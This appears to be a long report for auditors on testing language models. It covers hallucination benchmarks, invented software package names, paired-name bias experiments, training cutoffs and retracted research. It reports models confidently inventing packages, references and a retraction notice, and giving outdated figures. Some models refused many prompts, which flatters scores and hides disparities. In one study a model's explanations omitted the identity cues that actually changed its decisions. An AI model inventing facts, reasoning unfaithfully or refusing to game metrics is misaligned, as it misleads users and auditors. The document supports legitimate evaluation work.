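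The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined. The model still gets 20 questions wrong, but its rate is now 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 67%.

Results on the first version of the benchmark were less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, but that was enough to cancel the gain in accuracy and leave the net scores level.

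A low hallucination rate may reflect caution rather than knowledge. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. An auditor should therefore never accept a hallucination rate without also seeing the model's accuracy.

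The four grades suit some uses better than others. If a benefits assistant told the applicant with $1,710 a month that the limit was "about $1,700", a grader might call that partly correct, so it would not count as a hallucination. The applicant would still wrongly conclude that they were over the limit. The 2025 grading instructions also accept a height of 1.75 metres for a man who is 1.73 metres tall, but reject "1.5" as the name of software version 1.5.0. For dollar limits, an auditor needs to require an exact match every time.

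A leaderboard score listed under one model's name can include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's default fallback, which in Fable 5.1 sent another Claude model any requests flagged for safety. For Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An organisation that uses the model without the fallback needs the second set.

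Overall scores can hide differences between subjects. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. All the questions were in English, and many came from American and British sources, so an agency can't use the scores to judge the answers its Spanish-speaking applicants would get.

There is no sign that publishing some of the questions in Artificial Analysis's benchmark has inflated the results, although developers could train on those questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

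### Questions with no true answer

Another way to build a benchmark is to ask about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, split up real terms and names and recombined the pieces into 62,411 new ones, such as the supposed conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They need no reference answers because they count any response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. They report hallucinations as a share of all questions.

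Six small open models failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether a term existed, and on 33.4% of questions about what it meant. An applicant is more likely to ask "When does this benefit pay out?" than "Does this benefit exist?", so a test that asked only whether benefits exist would make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

The method is easy to copy. An auditor can ask a benefits assistant about an invented programme or form number and count how often it answers as if the invention were real. The invented names need checking by hand, though. One of Jung and Gonen's terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explained the term as a skin reaction to the drug would arguably have said nothing false.

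Abstentions need checking too. Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstained on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. The auditor should mix real programmes with invented ones, or a deployment that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

### OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it included a hallucination rate from its own internal benchmark. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a *Fortune* article, compares archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copy, from 2:23 p.m., and 2% in a copy from 5:20 p.m. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% between the same two copies. Both figures were back at their original values by the time the article appeared the next day.

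OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. This explanation is reasonable, but noise of a few points is as large as the 4.2% figure, so by OpenAI's account a customer can't treat that figure as clearly different from 2% or 6%.

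Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values. This suggests a temporary change in the test or the grading, followed by a return to the old results, rather than three independent runs. OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card, the technical document published with the model, doesn't even give the number of test items. That number matters here. On a test of 500 items, 4.2% is 21 errors and 2% is 10, and two independent runs would differ that much by chance roughly one time in twenty. On 5,000 items, the counts would be 210 and 100, and chance would be a very poor explanation. (Two runs on the same questions normally differ less than this calculation assumes.)

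The announcement also included a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort", so a customer who uses a cheaper effort setting may get worse results. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by the late changes, because the model version, settings and grading often change in the days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

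An auditor can ask a vendor for the following.

| Ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| The number of questions and of wrong answers | Nobody can work out a margin of error without them |
| The denominator, and how abstentions, partial answers and refusals count | The same responses can give 12% or 57% |
| The model version, effort setting and any fallback model | The organisation may be renting something different |
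| Whether the model had web search or documents | A recall score doesn't describe a deployment with retrieval |
| The grader, and how often people agreed with it on a sample | Grading errors can raise or lower the rate |
| Earlier published values, with the reason for each change | A revised test can look like a better model |

Discrepancies can also be simple mistakes. The launch announcement for the first version of the Omniscience benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one paragraph and 26% two paragraphs later.

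### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of shared code that they install by name from a public registry. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. A false package name is unusually easy to detect because a program can look it up in the registry.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models of 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 pieces of code. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. The best single result was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses in two programming languages, Python and JavaScript. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named. The best of them was therefore about level with the best of the earlier group, and the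 one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stood out. (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later.)

An attacker can register a package name that a model invented, then run malicious code on the computer of anyone who installs the suggested package.

Churilov calculated the rate both as a share of the packages named and as a share of all responses. The last column below is a further calculation that excludes refusals, which in this study include empty responses.

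| Model | Packages named that were invented | All responses with an invented package | Refusals | Non-refused responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

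GPT-5.4-mini is worst on the first measure and best on the second, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts and a refusal names no packages. Its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 on the second measure is also small enough to be due to chance. When refusals are excluded, it ranks third. The last column is still an imperfect comparison, because the prompts a model refuses may be harder or easier than the rest. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

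The published rates also depended on what counted as an invention. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November 2026 Churilov checked every name against the live registries and corrected the counting rules, and each model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions dropped from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group removed, 189 mentions, came from correct code. Some Python packages are installed under one name and used in a program under another, and the earlier count had treated the second name as invented. Another 51 mentions were of packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from an old list. An auditor who finds a surprisingly high error rate should read a sample of the supposed errors before reporting it.

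All five models invented the same 104 package names, which account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names in the study, or 42%. Asking a second model to confirm a package name would be weak protection, since models from different companies often make the same mistake. A registry lookup avoids this problem, but it shows only that a package exists, not that it is safe.

### What a benchmark score can support

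Benchmarks are useful for choosing a model. A benefits office can drop candidates that have both low accuracy and a high rate of wrong answers, provided the scores use the same test version and denominator. It should give most weight to scores on the subject closest to its own work, and ignore score differences within the noise.

Benchmark results also give a first view of inherent risk. Of the hard questions Fable 5.2 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 57% and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. If retrieval fails and the model has to rely on memory, the auditor should expect the assistant to state a wrong figure in many cases rather than say it has none, so failed searches are worth testing early in the audit. The benchmark's instructions said that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, and an office whose own instructions don't say this may see even more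 guessing.

An organisation can't learn the error rate on its own questions from a benchmark. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini invented 1.5% and 1.8% of the packages it named on the two sets of prompts taken from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions. These were the lowest rates of any model. On one of the two sets that a model had written, it invented 6.3%, the highest rate of any model. The model and the package registries were the same throughout, and only the source of the questions changed.

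The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard, and the model answers them without documents. Fable 5.2's 12% therefore doesn't mean that a benefits office handling 1,000 questions a month will give 120 wrong answers. The number could be far lower if most applicants ask simple questions that the document store covers, or higher if many ask in October about limits that have just changed. To estimate it, the auditor has to run a sample of the office's own questions through the deployment that applicants use.

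## Experiments that change only the person described

Paired tests, which change only the person in an otherwise identical case, are older than language models, and economists have long used them to study employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés bearing distinctively White or distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Later researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers.

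### How a paired test works

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), and their design is a good one for auditors to copy.

The audit began with a hiring decision. Models rated applicants for teaching jobs from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), and the results depended on the cut-off for success. When GPT-3.5 rated the real applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants at a cut-off of 5, worse at 4 and about equally well at 3. These comparisons were imprecise and could not separate bias from real differences in qualifications, so a paired test was needed.

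The second step was to find realistic cases. Gaebler and colleagues obtained applications from a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview.

They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They used twenty different names for each group so that the effect of a particular name would not be mistaken for an effect of race. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

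An auditor also has to rerun unchanged cases to measure how often the answers vary. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the noise floor. They cite a test of a clinical assistant in which rerunning the same prompt changed the action in 8.7% of pairs overall, but in 17.9% of pairs about caution with controlled substances. If changing a patient's gender flips 18% of the decisions about controlled substances, those flips may all be noise.

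The last step is to compare the outputs within each pair. The direction of the differences is more informative than their number. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in name. The model treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, giving a callback to only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. Noise would have favored each group about equally often. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, so the callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White candidates. An auditor with only 200 pairs would expect about 12 with different outcomes, too few to establish a gap of this size.

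### Hiring and investment

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or changed the location to a mostly White district in West Virginia. A later account of the research, Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, extends the finding to 11 models and describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

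Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read a real job posting and a fictitious candidate's profile, then answered yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. Some results appear below, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
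| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black and female names slightly, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap on either measure.

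These prompts were short, though, and short prompts can hide bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models IT résumés and always told them not to discriminate. With little other context, the racial gap was close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate, and 15 points with particular wordings. Every bias that the added context produced favoured Black or female candidates.

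An auditor therefore has to test the deployment's complete instructions, including the company description and the selection rule, because a system that is biased in use could pass a test with a simplified prompt.

Reading the model's explanations cannot replace the test. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them. They were able to reduce the gaps between groups to below 2.5 points by editing the model's internal representation of race and gender, which requires white-box access.

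Salary estimates can favour men even when callbacks don't. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They had five older models estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter, the difference was $899.

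Not all of that gap is an effect of gender, because the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues reran 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An auditor who changes several things at once, as Keita and colleagues did at first, needs a second test to separate their effects.

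Botelho and Wang (2026) had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names. Across 26,000 evaluations, the model did not systematically give founders from underrepresented minorities lower scores. It ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win. These founders would therefore not benefit if a fund backed only its top choice, but an auditor who looked only at average ranks might conclude that the model favoured them.

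Botelho and Wang also gave GPT simulated opinions from a biased human evaluator. The model corrected openly identity-based bias more readily than the same kind of bias presented as neutral business criticism, but even its corrections of open bias were small. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, they interpret this as the model suppressing overt discrimination without changing how it evaluates a pitch. The results fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a model that merely avoids extreme rankings for certain names.

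### Emergency and pain care

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. The differences for some other groups were much larger. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

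The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless. This extra care isn't necessarily better, because an unnecessary procedure is a harm. A paired test can show that two patients got different advice, but a clinician has to decide which advice was wrong.

Older research on pain treatment found differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but newer models did better in a later test. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race and sex, indicating them by a label or only by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after a correction for the roughly 69 that would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

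That result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. Young and Matthews could rule out any difference of more than one point on the ten-point pain scale. For opioid decisions, their first study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. An auditor who reports "no difference found" should also report how large a difference the test could have missed.

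The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the high opioid dose to the same White male patients in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%, although the configurations also differed in software and prompt format. A model that gives everyone the wrong dose would treat all patients equally badly, and a paired test would not detect the error.

### Unequal wording, omissions and refusals

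Many deployments produce summaries and letters that people use to make decisions, rather than making the decisions themselves. Auditors cannot find bias in these documents by comparing yes and no answers.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 real care records of older people from a London council and produced a version of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions. Of the two newer models, both from 2024, Google's Gemma produced summaries with significant gender differences, but Meta's Llama 3 did not.

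| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Both statements are true, so a check for hallucinations would not flag either one. Rickman also searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities across all four models, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

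Councils allocate care by need, so these omissions could lead to less care for women, though Rickman didn't test whether they do. The models are also small and more than two years old, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a current model from either company behaves the same way. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* sensibly concludes from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision.

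Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than those of men, probably because they mentioned fewer illnesses, so a simple tone score would have misled an auditor into thinking that women were treated better. Scoring tools can also be biased. Rickman tried three on the original records and dropped one because it gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender. An auditor who uses an automated grader should run the same check before trusting its scores.

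*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) breaks framing into eight measurable features to make wording testable, and compares them between paired outputs. Paul and Nandy are concerned with differences in tone, hedging and specificity. At a benefits office, an auditor could count how many letters state the amount, the deadline and the right to appeal, and compare the counts between groups.

Differences in wording can also come from the input. Keita and colleagues found that the models described female candidates in warmer terms and male candidates in more assertive ones, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed the words they had added to the résumés.

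Refusals need to be counted separately, because excluding them would hide a model that refuses one group more often. Gao and colleagues excluded any response without a yes or no, which is common practice. Suppose an auditor sends a benefits assistant 1,000 questions for each of two groups. The assistant refuses 100 from the first group and 20 from the second, and answers 90% of each group's remaining questions correctly. Accuracy on answered questions is the same for both groups, but the first gets 810 correct answers and the second gets 882.

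### Why the direction of bias differs between studies

Studies of GPT-3.5 have found bias in both directions. The model rated women and minorities higher in the school district experiment, favoured White and male names for callbacks, and estimated higher salaries for men. The studies did not all use the same release of the model, but they also differed in almost everything else.

One explanation is that safety training after 2023 overcorrected an older bias. Gao and colleagues prefer this explanation, and point out that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as we would expect if both preferences had the same cause. But they tested only one model from 2023. Also, of their two Llama models, released four months apart, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger by a statistically insignificant 0.16. The explanation is plausible but unproved, because nobody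 in these studies trained the same model with and without the safety training.

Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that prompt detail matters, because they changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. In their tests, context changed the size of the gap but not its direction. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused the gap, but the gap persisted when they deleted that language. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some openly available models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage, so an employer could reverse the bias by rewriting the advertisement.

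Results also depend on the outcome measured. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a think-tank report, found that most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but were close to parity for layoffs and evictions. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones. The same model could select more women for interviews and suggest lower salaries for them, so an auditor should test each output the organisation uses.

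Keita and colleagues note that a name conveys education and income as well as race. If a model marks down names that suggest poverty, the results of a name test could look like racial bias. Such a penalty could explain part of GPT-3.5's preference for White names, but it's a poor explanation for the later models' preference for Black ones, unless those models favour signs of disadvantage. None of the hiring experiments described here varied class and race separately.

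Different signals of the same identity produce different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and White users were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.98) when the kind of signal was the same, but the correlation between different signals of the same race was only 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

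Prompt detail, the outcome and the signal of identity are the best-supported explanations because researchers have varied each of them directly. An auditor can't infer the direction of bias in a deployment from the literature or from a vendor's test of a different task. It is safest to test the deployment's own decision with at least two kinds of identity signal.

### Objections to the method

Critics object that invented cases are tidier than real ones. This is a fair criticism of the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but less so of experiments that used real job applications or care records. Half of Omar's emergency cases were also real, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Young and Matthews drafted their six original cases with help from a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. So they repeated the test on 50 clinician-written cases and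 again found no difference.

Real cases have their own drawback, because some make no sense when the person described is changed. Rickman had to exclude records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models summarise those records, where gender may matter most.

Another objection is that a model may not associate the names with the intended groups. An easy check is to prompt it to identify the group. In the study by Keita and colleagues, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%. In most of the other cases, they answered that the group was unclear. Comparisons with the "White" résumés were therefore closer to comparisons with a person of unstated race. Even if a model identifies the group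 correctly when prompted, that information may not affect its decisions.

The hardest objection is that people disagree about what fairness requires when groups differ. A paired test assumes that files differing only in the marker deserve the same treatment. That assumption holds when the marker is irrelevant to the task, and Tonneau and colleagues restricted their questions to such cases. In medicine, however, the right treatment sometimes depends on the patient's sex. In hiring, some people would defend a small preference for Black applicants to offset employers' preference for White ones, whereas Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. A paired test can measure a preference but can't determine whether it is fair, so the organisation has to choose its standard before the auditor starts, as the dispute over the COMPAS scores showed.

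### Unequal outcomes that a paired test misses

A system can pass a paired test and still produce unequal outcomes. Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone with a gap in their work history and passes everyone else, and 30% of female applicants have a gap compared with 10% of male applicants. Changing the name on a résumé makes no difference, so the paired test finds no bias, but 70% of women pass the screen compared with 90% of men. To detect this disparity, the auditor has to compare results for the real applicants, and then ask whether the job justifies the rule.

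Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Gaebler and colleagues found that hiding names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in selection rates between real groups. A simple statistical program could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. One possible clue is the candidate's college. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, openly available models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly White ones, a bias that a test changing only names would have missed.

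Unequal outcomes can also arise before or after the decision that the auditor tests. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) mentions two examples from outside language models. A system that minimised advertising costs showed a job advertisement to fewer women than men, so fewer women had the chance to apply. After ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a request, researchers no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but they found it in which rides drivers later cancelled.

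## Tests over time: outdated knowledge and outdated audit results

Test results describe a system only as it was when tested. Afterward, the model's knowledge becomes more outdated as facts change, and the vendor may change the model. An auditor therefore needs to know how old the model's knowledge is and how long the audit's findings will remain valid.

### Measuring a training cutoff

Vendors usually declare a training cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs independently in *LLMLagBench* by asking models about dated news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model turn them into some 8,400 candidate questions, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand, or about seven a week. Each question needed an answer nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death, so they excluded questions about the dates of public holidays.

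Each model had instructions to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. The grader agreed closely with two people who scored answers to 500 of the questions.

The scores then go in date order, and a method called PELT checks them for sudden drops. It splits the series into stretches, each with its own average, and chooses the split with the lowest total of squared errors plus a penalty for each break. The penalty keeps it from marking a break at every bad week. Suppose a model scores 2 on each of 100 questions before June and 0 on each of 100 questions after it. A single average of 1 gives squared errors that add up to 200, while a break in June reduces them to zero, so PELT marks the break if the penalty is below 200.

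The measured dates often differ from the declared ones, and from what the models state when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
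| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Auditors clearly can't find a model's cutoff by asking the model. The developer's stated date was about right for Grok-4 but ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly on recent news, with an average of 0.19 after the drop, compared with 0.72 before it.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text. However, 13 of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023, so the questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text available to everyone may have changed. An auditor who finds a drop should put the same questions to another company's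 model before attributing the drop to the first company's training.

A model should mostly abstain from questions about events after its last measured drop. The abstention rate on these questions ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B abstained on 32%, so it tried to answer about two thirds of them despite having little or no knowledge of the events. Abstention also complicates the measurement, because a model that declines every question after a certain date may score lower than its knowledge would allow.

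Many of the news questions contain a date, which warns the model that it may not know the answer. Users' questions often contain no such warning. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. It answered from American standards with higher thresholds, which they call outdated, and expressed no doubt. The European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. (A European limit doesn't replace an American one, so the answer's fault depends partly on where the workers are. A good answer would have asked.)

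An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) helps explain why measured cutoffs can fall well before declared ones. According to Pęzik and colleagues, the study used a model's probabilities to find which period's text the model predicts best, and traced the gap to two faults in the training data. Recent web crawls contain a lot of old material, and developers had failed to remove many duplicates, so old text can outnumber new text, as in the earlier example of the SNAP limits. Auditors need access to the model's probabilities to use this method.

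### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

In the hypothetical SNAP case, the auditor recognised $1,696 as outdated because it appeared in the previous year's table. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a large scale in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They wrote 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year, and checked the answers against dated records in Wikidata, a public database. When a model named Tuchel as the coach of the football club PSG in 2026, the answer was outdated because Tuchel had held the job earlier. When it named Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, they classed the answer as invented because it matched nobody in that club's records. The "invented" label is less certain, because the records may be incomplete.

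They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal values of six small models at the moment each began its answer. The probe separated outdated from invented answers with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The outdated answers in this comparison all named people or owners who were no longer in place at the model's cutoff. The comparison left out the more obvious case, in which the model names whoever was in place at the cutoff.

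Another probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model that gave the old income limit with 90% confidence passed every confidence check. A model's training data can't cover later events, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact is of a kind likely to change.

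The probes need white-box access, but Elbadry and colleagues also tested a method that needs none. It estimates the chance that a fact has changed from how often it changed before:

chance of change = 1 − e^(−rate × years since the cutoff)

A rule that has changed once in ten years has a rate of 0.1 changes a year, so the chance that it has changed by 18 months after the cutoff is about 14%. For a rule that changes about once a year, the chance is about 78%. Predicting from past changes in this way reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. In a simulation that allowed checks on only 20% of answers, using past changes to choose which answers to check caught 49% of the outdated ones. Using the probe caught 63%, and choosing the answers the model was least sure of caught 45%.

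When rules change on a schedule, a benefits office can do better than the formula. SNAP income limits change every October, so the office should assume the model's figure is old once an October has passed since the model's cutoff. The formula is more useful for rules that change at irregular intervals, such as a state's asset test.

### Retracted research

Journals retract a paper when they find serious faults in it, but the text stays in circulation. Models trained on it may continue to present its findings as sound.

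*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three openly available models, without web access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%.

Those figures may understate the models' knowledge of retractions. The prompt asked for answers based on the title and abstract, and many replies said only that the text mentioned no retraction. Also, Thelwall chose papers retracted before October 2023 because the models' cutoffs were supposedly at least nine months later. If GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge becomes sparse in September 2023, it had little chance to learn about the latest retractions in the set.

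The models rarely made the opposite error. In about 49,000 usable answers about full articles that no journal had retracted, they claimed a retraction 55 times. In one of these answers, the model invented a complete retraction notice alleging plagiarism by the authors.

Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of the intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions, but only about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt. This suggests that the author's reputation partly influenced their answers. When the researchers tested the chatbots again three months later, some had begun to call papers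 "worth double-checking" instead of giving a definite answer.

Users seldom ask about retractions. In an earlier test, also reported by Retraction Watch, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 papers, all retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention a problem in any of the 6,510 reports.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions that each described the conclusion of a retracted stem-cell paper and asked which study had reached it. A correct answer therefore had to name the paper and mention its retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and failed to mention the retraction in 27 or 28 of them (the article's text and table differ by one). DeepSeek-V3 would have ranked first in a test that counted only the use of retracted papers, because it used just one, but it invented references in 82 answers.

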